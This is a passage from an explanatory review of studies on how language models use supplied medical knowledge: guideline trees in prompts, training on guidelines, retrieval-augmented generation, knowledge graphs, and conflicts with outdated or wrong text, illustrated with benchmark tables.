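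Flawed questions may also explain some of the 22% that GPT-4.1 got wrong with the tree. Li and colleagues generated 16,000 questions and kept those that scored well on ten criteria. Six annotators (a medical student and five people from biology or public health) rated 500 questions by hand, and language models then assigned most of the scores. A question could pass with 3 out of 5 for its fit to the path, a score defined in the guide as "Multiple inaccuracies but generally reasonable". A model that followed the tree faithfully might not reach the answer marked correct for such a question.

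Having the tester pick the tree probably made little difference. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right tree from the case, and it was correct 98% of the time. That choice is easy, though, because the case usually names the cancer. Inferring a heart problem from breathlessness and swollen ankles is much harder.

Huang and colleagues also built their cases from paths through trees, removing the last few findings before the leaf, and they warn that the resulting gains "likely overstate real-world open-book performance". Without the trees, Qwen3-4B, a very small model, was less accurate than the much larger Qwen3-30B, but with them it was more accurate, by 7 points when three findings were missing and 16 when four were.

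The large gains on these tests are consistent with DiReCT's small ones. In DiReCT, hospital physicians wrote the notes without referring to the graph, and the model received the premises only after it had chosen a disease category. MedGUIDE and ClinGuide-MT mainly measure whether a model can apply a rule to a case built from that rule. A hospital should expect gains somewhere between the two, depending on how closely its notes resemble the wording of its guidelines.

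### Is it better to train the rule into the model?

Instead of putting a rule in the prompt, a developer can train the model on it, so that it becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge. Li and colleagues tried this on six models by training them on the text of the 55 trees, which each model saw eight times. The models then answered the questions without a tree in the prompt:

| Accuracy on MedGUIDE (%) | No tree | Trained on the trees | Tree in the prompt |
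|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 50.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 49.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9 | 48.4 | 62.5 |
| Medalpaca-7B | 41.2 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.2 | 31.7 | 35.4 |
| Meditron-7B | 17.0 | 33.3 | 29.2 |

For five of the six models, the training raised scores by about half a point. Meditron-7B gained 16 points, but it started below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have had trouble answering in the required form. If so, the gain is weak evidence that it learned the cancer guidelines.

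The experiment doesn't show why the training failed. The models may not have learned the trees, or they may have learned them and been unable to apply them to a patient. Asking the trained models to recite a branch would have distinguished between these explanations.

*MedGuideX* describes a more elaborate method, in which models practise applying guidelines instead of reading them. The researchers converted recommendations from 841 guideline documents into 2,793 short programs, each of which takes a patient's findings and returns the recommended action. They ran the programs on invented patients to produce about 10,000 questions with answers. About half of the questions ask how the recommendation would change if one finding were different.

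Training on these questions raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.9% on four medical benchmarks not built from the guidelines. Training the same model on the plain text of guidelines lowered the average by 4.8 points. Together with the MedGUIDE result, this suggests that training a model on guideline text helps little unless the model is also trained to apply the guidelines.

The researchers also tested whether this practice helps when the rule is in the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote 100 cases from guidelines that the trained model had never seen, and two variants of each. One variant changed a finding but kept the same recommended action, and the other changed a finding that altered the action. Every model received the guideline passage and all the patient's data. Accuracy over the 300 cases was 58.7% for the original Qwen3.5-9B, 68.3% for the trained version,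 and 64.3% for a control model trained on the same questions but with answers that a language model had written directly from the guideline text.

The trained model can't have memorised these rules, so the 10 extra points must come from applying them better. A hospital could therefore train a model on worked examples and still put the current guideline in the prompt. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the answer key, so the test measures agreement with another model rather than with physicians. The scores also don't show how much the passage helped, because every model had it.

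Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared prompting with training as ways to get models to calculate intensive-care scores such as SOFA, which gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15,000 worked examples from real patient records. The other models received the full scoring rules and one worked example in the prompt. The trained model gave the correct total SOFA score for a patient's first 24 hours in 97.9% of cases. The best prompted model, Qwen3.6-27B, was correct in 44.1% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 23.6%.

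The trained model saw 15,000 examples and the others saw one, as Staniek and colleagues acknowledge, so its seemingly decisive lead measures the value of extensive practice on one narrow task. The study did not test a model with neither the rules nor the training, so how much the rules in the prompt helped is unknown.

Some of the prompted models' errors also seem implausible. SAPS-II, a second score in the study, assigns points by age. Qwen3.6-27B extracted the patient's age correctly every time but assigned the right number of points in only 17% of cases, although this only requires finding the age in a list of bands. Llama 3.1 70B extracted 97% of the ages correctly and got the points right in 20% of cases. A program extracted the scores from the models' text, and Staniek and colleagues note that it may penalise answers in an unexpected format. An unclear prompt or a parsing problem seems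 at least as likely an explanation as an inability to match ages to bands.

Training has an advantage over prompting when nobody has written the rule down. Staniek and colleagues adjusted the SOFA scores of patients with certain chronic conditions or treatments, to imitate exceptions that physicians at a particular hospital might make. The trained model learned these exceptions from examples and still got 97.9% of the total scores right, against 40.7% for the best prompted model. The prompted models had only one example from which to infer the exceptions. It is unknown how well they would have done with the exceptions spelled out in the prompt, a comparison that would be useful to a hospital with a short list of exceptions.

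### What is still hard once the rule is on the page?

A model given the right rule can still choose the wrong action. In the *MedGuideX* test, the original Qwen3.5-9B chose the correct action for 66 of the 100 unedited cases, but for only 49 of the 100 cases in which an edited finding called for a different action. It got both versions right for 35 of the 100 pairs. Training raised this to 51, so the trained model still made at least one error in 49 pairs, even though it had the guideline passage and all the data.

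A correct action doesn't prove that the model followed the right branch. Two language models checked whether the trained model's written reasoning applied the relevant condition to the decisive findings. One accepted 59% of the 300 answers and the other 60%, although 68% of the actions were correct. So in about one in eight correct answers, the stated reasons didn't support the action.

Reading the values from the record can be harder than applying the rule to them. Among the prompted models in the intensive-care study, Qwen3.6-27B was one of the best readers. How well it did depended on the measurement:

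| Value needed for SOFA, first 24 hours | Correctly extracted by Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
|---|---|
| Platelet count | 95.9 |
| Creatinine | 95.6 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 31.6 |
| Bilirubin | 28.9 |
| Urine output | 28.1 |

The model has to add up a day's measurements to get the urine output, while for most other values it has to find the highest or lowest. That may explain the low score for urine, but the table shows no obvious reason why bilirubin is so much harder than creatinine. The fine-tuned model extracted all five values correctly in at least 96% of cases, so the information was in the records. A wrong value can lead to a wrong score even if the model applies the rule correctly.

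The short cases in MedCalc-Bench are easier to read. GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong when it was given the specification and guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those questions to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model that could also search the web and use tools, and it solved 140 of them. He attributed 29 of the other 58 to the model and 19 to faults in the answer key or the scoring, and could not decide about 10. If GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be between 94.7% and 97.4%. He didn't test that assumption, but the result suggests that a strong model with the formula and a calculator makes few mistakes when the case is short and complete.

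Patients' records are often incomplete, and ClinGuide-MT shows what happens then. When the tested model asks for a finding, another language model answers from the case. Here are the results for GPT-5-mini with three findings missing, divided by whether it obtained all three:

| GPT-5-mini | Cases without the trees | Correct (%) | Cases with the trees | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained all three findings | 121 | 72 | 258 | 98 |
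| Missed at least one | 241 | 49 | 108 | 69 |

The trees helped GPT-5-mini ask better questions and make better use of the replies. If they had improved only its questions, leaving its accuracy within each row unchanged, its overall score would have risen by about 8 points instead of 33. This estimate is rough, because the cases in which it obtained everything may have been easier to begin with, but it suggests that most of the gain came from knowing what the findings meant.

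Most of the remaining errors come from missing information. With the trees, GPT-5-mini got 43 of the 370 cases wrong, and in at least 33 of these it had answered without all three findings. It could have kept asking, since the tree in its prompt listed what it still needed. The test may have caused some of these gaps, because the model that supplies the findings also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues manually checked 200 of its replies and found that 7% were clear mismatches, such as matching a question about the type of hair loss to one about its duration.

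A weaker model may still answer incorrectly when it has complete information and the right tree. In cases where the model had the trees and obtained all three findings in the right order, gpt-oss-20B was correct in 75% of 155 cases and GPT-5-mini in 98% of 243.

Sometimes the missing value can't be supplied because the measurement hasn't been taken yet. To predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Staniek and colleagues had the models forecast each patient's measurements for the next 24 hours and calculate SOFA from the forecast. The trained model still applied the scoring rules almost perfectly to its forecasts, but its total score matched the patient's real one in only 20.3% of cases. Qwen3.6-27B, given the rules and a single example in its prompt, matched it in 21.9%.

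## Does knowledge still help when it has to be retrieved?

Retrieved knowledge usually helps less than a rule the tester selected by hand, and it can make a strong model less accurate. In early tests of medical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), published in 2024, accuracy rose by as much as 18%. More recent studies mostly find that accuracy rises or falls by a few percentage points. One reason is that a standard search often returns passages that lack the information needed to answer the question.

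### From the case to the answer

A RAG system can fail during the search or later, when the model has to pick out the useful passages and apply them to the patient. Suppose it uses the note on the invented 71-year-old woman as its query. A common type of search system converts the query and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A leaflet about getting breathless on the stairs could easily be closer to her note than a guideline table that puts the limit for HFrEF at 40%, though only the table helps determine her subtype. The collection may not include that guideline at all, or the table may rank 17th when the search returns only 16 passages. If the table does reach the prompt, the model may overlook it, or follow a passage on sleep apnoea that was retrieved because the note mentions three pillows.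 If the model already knew the limit, even a perfect search would not change its answer.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, introduced the MIRAGE benchmark and a set of search tools, MedRAG. MIRAGE combines 7,663 questions from five existing collections, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) report in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* that retrieval raised scores by up to 18% over step-by-step reasoning without it. The models tested were those of the time, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

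Xiong and colleagues could check whether the search had found the right documents for only two of the five question collections, PubMedQA and BioASQ. Both contain questions based on research papers in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, so a search of PubMed has a good chance of finding the answer. The other three consist of examination questions with no record of which documents support the answer, and they left open whether the retrieved passages helped with those questions.

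### What experts found in the passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts read the passages retrieved for 200 questions. Patients had sent 100 of the questions to an online consultation service, and the other 100 were case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question came with a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. A search system trained on PubMed searches returned 16 passages per question from a collection of PubMed articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without the passages, giving 800 responses.

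The experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared every passage with every required fact and traced the models' references back to the passages. Nine residents and fellows then judged whether the statements in each response were true and whether it included the required facts. They didn't know which model had written a response or whether it had used retrieval. The prompts gave the same task and citation instructions in both conditions, so this is close to a matched comparison. But there was no placebo, so the effect of the passages includes the effect of their length.

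Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, meaning that they at least partly supported one required fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. The search did worse on the case questions, which are closer to diagnosis:

| Result of the search (%) | Patient questions | Case questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 28.1 | 15.5 |
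| Questions with no relevant passage | 25 | 37 |
| Required facts covered | 53.6 | 27.8 |

The lists of required facts for the case questions are imperfect. GPT-4o selected the facts from expert explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with its choices 81% of the time. A passage with useful background but no listed fact also counted as irrelevant. Even so, 15.5% is a poor result unless such errors were very common.

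Kim and colleagues then looked at which passages the models cited:

| Citations | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant (%) | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Relevant passages that the model cited (%) | 48.5 | 27.4 |
| Required facts covered by the cited passages (%) | 30.6 | 22.1 |
| References that came from none of the passages (%) | 11.1 | 34.5 |

Both models chose relevant passages more often than chance (about 22%), but most of the passages they cited were irrelevant, and they left at least half of the relevant ones uncited. The models also cited some references from memory. The researchers looked up a sample of these and couldn't confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. A physician who checks a reference may therefore be unable to find the paper, or may find that it doesn't support the answer.

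The responses got slightly worse with retrieval on every measure:

| Change with retrieval (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were factual | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Responses containing every required fact in full | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Required facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |

With ordinary retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a drop of 12 responses out of 200. Responses averaged about 20 statements, and one false statement was enough to fail a response, so a small rise in the error rate per statement has a large effect on this measure. By McNemar's test, the drop would be statistically significant only if no more than 36 responses had changed in total, counting both those that improved and those that got worse. The experts also agreed only moderately on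 what counted as factual. The result is better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to improve GPT-4o's answers than that it did serious harm.

Irrelevant passages can mislead a model. GPT-4o, for example, wrongly gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but examined how the body processes the drug, not its safety. Across all responses, Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

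Omissions followed a similar pattern. The next table gives the completeness score, the share of required facts in the response, with half credit for a partly stated fact:

| Was a supporting passage available? | GPT-4o, without retrieval | GPT-4o, with retrieval | Llama, without retrieval | Llama, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
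| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

The last row is the most worrying because when the search missed a fact, Llama often left out something it had included from memory when it had no passages. It seems to have limited its answer to what the passages contained. The gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret. A model that omits a fact is less likely to cite a passage for it, so the missing citation may be a result of the omission rather than its cause.

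### Why stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the search in two ways. They had the model answer without passages, then used that answer and its reasoning as the search query. They also trained a small model on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. If it discarded every passage, the main model answered from memory. They then tested nine models on 2,374 questions from five medical question sets, and four of the nine on 1,278 published cases from the *JAMA* journals.

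| Model | Question sets, closed-book (%) | Change with ordinary retrieval | Change with improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
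| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Improved retrieval beat ordinary retrieval for every model, but its advantage over the closed-book score shrank as that score rose. The same trend appeared in the JAMA cases, where improved retrieval added 5.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4, which had the highest closed-book score (85.4%), lost 5.0 points with ordinary retrieval and 1.0 with improved retrieval, though the 1.0-point loss could be due to chance.

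Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what the collection contains, so the passages add little and can still mislead. A short calculation supports this. Let a be a model's closed-book accuracy. Suppose that passages correct a share f of the answers it would otherwise get wrong, and spoil a share g of those it would otherwise get right. The change in accuracy is then

f(1 − a) − g·a

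With f = 11% and g = 5.5%, values chosen to fit the weakest and strongest models in the table, the formula gives +2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and −2.6 for GPT-5.4. It also gives +0.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.9 for Qwen3.5-27B, close to the observed +0.7 and −2.0. The fit is worse for GPT-4o, where the formula gives −1.5 and the observed change is +0.2. Ordinary retrieval could therefore correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at the same rates in every model and still hurt the strong models, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. With these values, the break-even point is a closed-book accuracy of 67%. The study doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, so f and g remain guesses.

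The filter may also have helped GPT-5.4 by showing it less text. A run with the same number of randomly chosen passages would have tested this.

Results might differ for knowledge a model can't have learned, such as a hospital's own protocol or the 2026 definition of heart failure. Public question sets seldom test such knowledge. Kim and colleagues also didn't test agentic retrieval, in which a model decides when to search, reads the results and searches again. Many current systems work this way, and they may not show the same losses as a single fixed search.

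Retrieval helped most on real patient records. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were given 2,019 dermatology consultation notes and listed possible diagnoses without any answer options. Ordinary retrieval raised the accuracy of the 8B model's first diagnosis by 8.2 percentage points, and improved retrieval raised it by 10.5 points, to 54.7%. For the 70B model, only improved retrieval produced a clear gain, of 5.3 points. Without answer options, a model has to come up with the disease itself, and a retrieved passage that mentions a rare skin condition can help. Privacy rules kept the two OpenAI models out of this test, so it can't show whether a stronger model would gain as much.

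Dermatologists also assessed the smaller model's lists for 40 of these patients without knowing which method had produced them. At least one of the first three diagnoses was appropriate for 72.5% of patients without retrieval, 75% with ordinary retrieval and 85% with the improved version. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for these differences. Each method missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six patients.

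### Why the studies disagree

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four collections. They conclude that retrieval yields "only small and inconsistent improvements", typically within 1 to 2 points. That describes the seven sets with free-text answers well. On those, the best average gain for any model was 1.2 points of ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference. On the three multiple-choice sets, most of the changes were losses:

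| Average accuracy (%) | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | HealthCareMagic | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.0 |

Only two of the 20 combinations beat the closed-book score, both by half a point or less. The three small models lost between 1.9 and 7.1 points. The retrieval prompt differed from the closed-book prompt only in adding the passages and a sentence asking the model to use them.

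Yahoo Answers, a general question-and-answer site, is a rough control for PubMed because it contains some health advice but is unlikely to answer a medical examination question. If the content of the PubMed abstracts had mattered much, the models should have done clearly better with PubMed than with Yahoo Answers. Three did slightly better and two did worse.

Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested forty configurations on MedQA, a set of 1,273 examination questions, with a collection of medical textbooks. The best one raised the accuracy of Med42, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters trained on medical text, by 4.95 points. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.00027), but it depends on how the model answers:

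| Med42 on MedQA (%) | No retrieval | Best result with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 55.5 | 60.5 |
| Reasons step by step first | 59.7 | 60.3 |

Letting the model reason raised its score almost as much as giving it the textbooks. When it reasoned, retrieval added only 0.6 points (p = 0.68), and a simpler search lowered its score to 57.1%. Retrieval was faster, taking about 14 minutes for the whole test, compared with 53 for reasoning. But if a study reported only the top row, readers would attribute the gain to the textbooks, even though the model could have achieved it without them.

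In the best configuration, the model also did some reasoning before searching, by rewriting each case as a short textbook-style query. In the published example, the question asks which chemical messenger an experiment describes, and the rewritten query already contains "IL-4", a candidate answer. Without rewriting, the best score was 59.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on this step. The other model, Gemma 3, gained at most 2.9 points, and 4 of its 16 retrieval configurations scored below its closed-book result.

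The prompt therefore explains much of the difference between Sultana and colleagues' result and the others, but it doesn't explain the early MIRAGE gains, because the MIRAGE baseline already included step-by-step reasoning. The older models had more errors to correct, and two of the five MIRAGE sets came from literature that the system could search. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found something similar on BioASQ, where searching PubMed raised Llama 3.1 70B's ROUGE-L score by 7 points, though on only 80 questions. Scores on the other free-text sets barely changed.

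The effect of retrieval also depends on the type of question and the collection searched. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ordinary retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.0% on MedMCQA, which has many short factual questions, but lowered it from 67.2% to 63.6% on MedQA, which describes patients at length. A short question resembles the textbook sentence that answers it, whereas a patient's history contains many details that can lead a search to irrelevant passages. With the improved method, only the full mixture of sources helped on every type of question. Using Wikipedia alone, or textbooks and guidelines alone, reduced accuracy on the JAMA cases.

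Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, which is a problem for this explanation. With PubMed, the same Llama model lost about 5 points on MedMCQA and gained slightly on MedQA. Its closed-book scores were also far higher than in the other study, at 80.8% on MedMCQA and 83.8% on MedQA. The 28-point gap between the studies on MedMCQA is too large to come from the choice of questions. The two teams must have prompted the model or scored its answers very differently, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable.

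### Is the problem the search or the reading?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use evidence, rather than the search, because four search methods gave nearly the same results. But the four methods could be equally poor, which seems quite likely given Kim and colleagues' figures. The passages in the Yale study lacked 59% of the required facts, so a model could not have extracted those facts from them, however well it read.

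A better test in the same study used 100 yes/no/maybe research questions from PubMedQA. For each question, every search method had found passages that a language model judged sufficient to answer it.

| Accuracy (%) | No retrieval | Sufficient passages | The same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
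| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

These results are for BM25, a search method that matches words. Poor search was clearly a large part of the problem for the two Llama models, which gained 17 and 25 points when given good passages. The Qwen models gained nothing, which fits the claim about weak use of evidence. Without passages, all five models scored only a little above the 33% expected from guessing, so the Qwen models didn't already know the answers and had room to improve. They may have misread the passages or answered "maybe" too often. Nourbakhsh and colleagues concede in their conclusion that they didn't measure the use of evidence directly.

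The Yale figures are also evidence that GPT-4o made poor use of the passages it retrieved. Even when it had received and cited a passage that supported a required fact, its completeness score for such facts was only 66.8%, three points higher than without retrieval. Better search alone wouldn't have made these answers complete, although some of the passages supported the fact only in part, and a model may leave out a fact to keep its answer short.

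Searching for knowledge and using what is found both lose information, and in the Yale study the search lost more. The large gains from gold knowledge in the previous section also suggest that the search is the weaker step, since many models that gain little from a search can apply the right rule when the tester supplies it.

*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark with tasks in English and Chinese, reports that retrieval improved results on all its tasks and that larger models benefited more, whereas Kim and colleagues found smaller benefits for stronger models. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may make better use of a good passage, as Llama 3.1 70B did on PubMedQA, but need one less often. Its net gain then depends on whether the questions require knowledge it lacks.

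### Does it help to search a graph?

A system can follow the links in a medical graph from the patient's findings to possible diagnoses, instead of looking for text that resembles the note. To show that the graph form itself is useful, a study would have to give the model the same facts once as a graph and once as plain sentences, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Of the studies of the three systems below, only the medIKAL study comes close to such a test.

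*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system built on UMLS, the general medical graph rejected for DiReCT because it lacks test values. DR.KNOWS finds the patient's medical concepts in the graph, ranks the paths that lead from them to possible diagnoses, and adds the best paths to the prompt. On hospital records, the highest scores came from T5, an older language model, after further training on prompts with these paths. It is unclear from the abstract whether the version without paths had the same prompt and training, or whether any version with the paths written out as ordinary text was tested. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the system as a whole than for the graph.

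*MedRAG* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different system from the 2024 toolkit of that name. Its graph groups diseases with similar symptoms and lists features that tell them apart, many of them written by a language model. For example, sitting typically worsens sciatica but eases pain from a narrowed spinal canal. The system finds the group that best fits the patient and gives the model that group's distinguishing features, along with the records of similar patients.

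On chronic pain patients from a Singapore hospital, the graph seemed to help every model choose among 33 diagnoses. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and GPT-4o from 60.4% to 73.2%. But the runs without the graph used a simple prompt, while those with it used one designed to guide the model's reasoning. The test set was also small, about a tenth of 551 patients, and Llama's gain corresponds to 12 patients out of 53. For Qwen2.5 72B, the published percentages fit 53 patients without the graph and 56 with it, so the two conditions may not have covered the same people.

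As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave the model features from a randomly chosen group of diseases. The correct features did better than the random ones, which suggests that their content mattered and not only the new prompt. The researchers did not include a plain-text version. On DDXPlus, a public set of artificial patients, the system scored 68.0%, only 1.2 points more than a simpler method that retrieved similar patients without a graph.

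*medIKAL* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses Chinese hospital records. The model first suggests diagnoses from memory, and the system adds candidates from a knowledge graph. The model then fills in a template that scores each candidate against the patient's symptoms, history and other details. With Qwen 7B, this method raised the F1 score from 35.5 to 36.9. F1 combines the share of suggested diagnoses that were right with the share of recorded diagnoses that the model found. In the version without the graph, the model made a diagnosis directly, with a different prompt and fewer steps, so this small gain doesn't come from the graph alone.

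Jia and colleagues also kept the rest of the system fixed and changed only how the final prompt presented the graph's knowledge:

| Form of the knowledge in the prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|
| List of related terms | 33.2 |
| Ordinary sentences | 33.5 |
| Triples (finding, relation, disease) | 34.1 |
| Chains of linked facts | 35.4 |
| Mind map | 35.6 |
| medIKAL's scoring template | 36.9 |

Triples scored 0.6 points higher than sentences, and chains and mind maps scored about 2 points higher. This is some evidence for the graph form, but it comes from one small, old model, and the chains may have included connections that the sentences left out. The template's larger advantage of 3.4 points is weak evidence about graphs, because the template also tells the model to score each candidate and checks the result against its first diagnosis. Sentences, triples and chains all scored below direct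 diagnosis without a graph, so adding knowledge in most of these forms didn't help.

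## What happens when the supplied text is wrong, or contradicts what the model learned?

When the text in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can err by keeping a wrong answer when the text is right, or by abandoning a right answer when the text is wrong. The second error differs from the harm done by irrelevant passages because the wrong text addresses the question. Such a text may be an outdated guideline, a colleague's mistaken diagnosis or a fabrication.

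An average score can hide both failures. Here are 100 invented notes, each tested with and without a supplied text:

| Supplied text | Answer without it | Answer with it | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Correct | Right | Right | 48 |
| Correct | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

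Supplying the text raises accuracy from 65% to 76%, but it also turns 13 right answers into wrong ones. When the text is wrong, the model loses 11 of the 15 answers it would otherwise have got right. A fifth of the texts are wrong, and the gain in accuracy would disappear if a third were.

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured both failures with 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They paired web pages that gave opposite answers, 920 pairs in all, and showed models one page, both or neither:

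| Accuracy (%) | No page | Correct page | Wrong page | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

GPT-4o gained 20 points from a correct page and lost 13 from a wrong one, so a single page would help it on average if at least 39% of the pages were correct. GPT-4.1-mini would need about 71%.

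Llama 3.1 8B did worse even with correct pages. It stayed wrong in 66.5% of the cases it had got wrong without a page, which Zhang and colleagues call over-reliance on parametric knowledge. But adding the correct page also turned right answers into wrong ones in 15.3% of all cases, which over-reliance can't explain. The pages averaged more than 2,300 words, so the model may have misread many of them. When the prompt included a page, it also instructed the model to answer from "the given contextual knowledge", so a model that followed a wrong page was following its instructions.

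### When guidelines change

The most detailed study of outdated medical text is Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They compared older and newer versions of clinical guidelines and had GPT-5 extract and check 1,709 changed recommendations. Some were new, some replaced older advice, and others changed a dose, a threshold or the group of patients concerned. The study has three conditions:

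| Condition | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | The clinical topic |
| Prior-only | The topic and the old recommendation, with its year |
| Full-evidence | The same as prior-only, plus supporting passages from the new guideline, with its year |

In the first two conditions, the model has to give the current recommendation. In the third, it has to update the old one. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the direction of the change (recognition), agreed clinically with the new guideline, and included every clinically important part of the change (full incorporation). These are the full-evidence results for six of the 14 models:

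| Model | Recognition (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Full incorporation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which was 32 points for Qwen3-4B and 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models. The errors don't suggest that this gap comes mainly from models repeating old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed incompatible old and new advice. The other common errors were omitting a detail or a critical condition, making only part of the change, and getting the strength of the recommendation or the patient group wrong.

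Some of the gap may arise because the prompt asked for a concise answer. The odds that an answer fully incorporated the new recommendation roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in the recommendation's length. Two physicians also assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample with extra cases of the harder types of change. They judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect. Clinical correctness is therefore the better guide to possible harm, and GPT-5.6 Sol still gave clinically incorrect answers for about one change in twelve.

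The type of change made some difference. Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 72.0% of removals but only 41.1% of replacements. It kept outdated content in about 11% of cases where a recommendation had changed in strength or been extended to more patients, compared with 3.0% for new recommendations, where there was little old advice to keep. A prompt telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The rate of full incorporation barely changed, which also suggests that the model's tendency to keep the old text wasn't the main problem.

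### The pull of an old recommendation

The prior-only condition shows the effect of an outdated text when nothing in the prompt corrects it, as happens when a hospital forgets to replace an old guideline in its database. Suppose a model gives the current recommendation for 70 of 100 topics from memory, for 55 when it sees only the old recommendation, and for 90 when it also sees the new evidence. The old text lowers the score by 15. Adding the new evidence raises it by 35, but 15 of those answers only make up for the damage done by the old text, so the gain over the closed-book score is 20.

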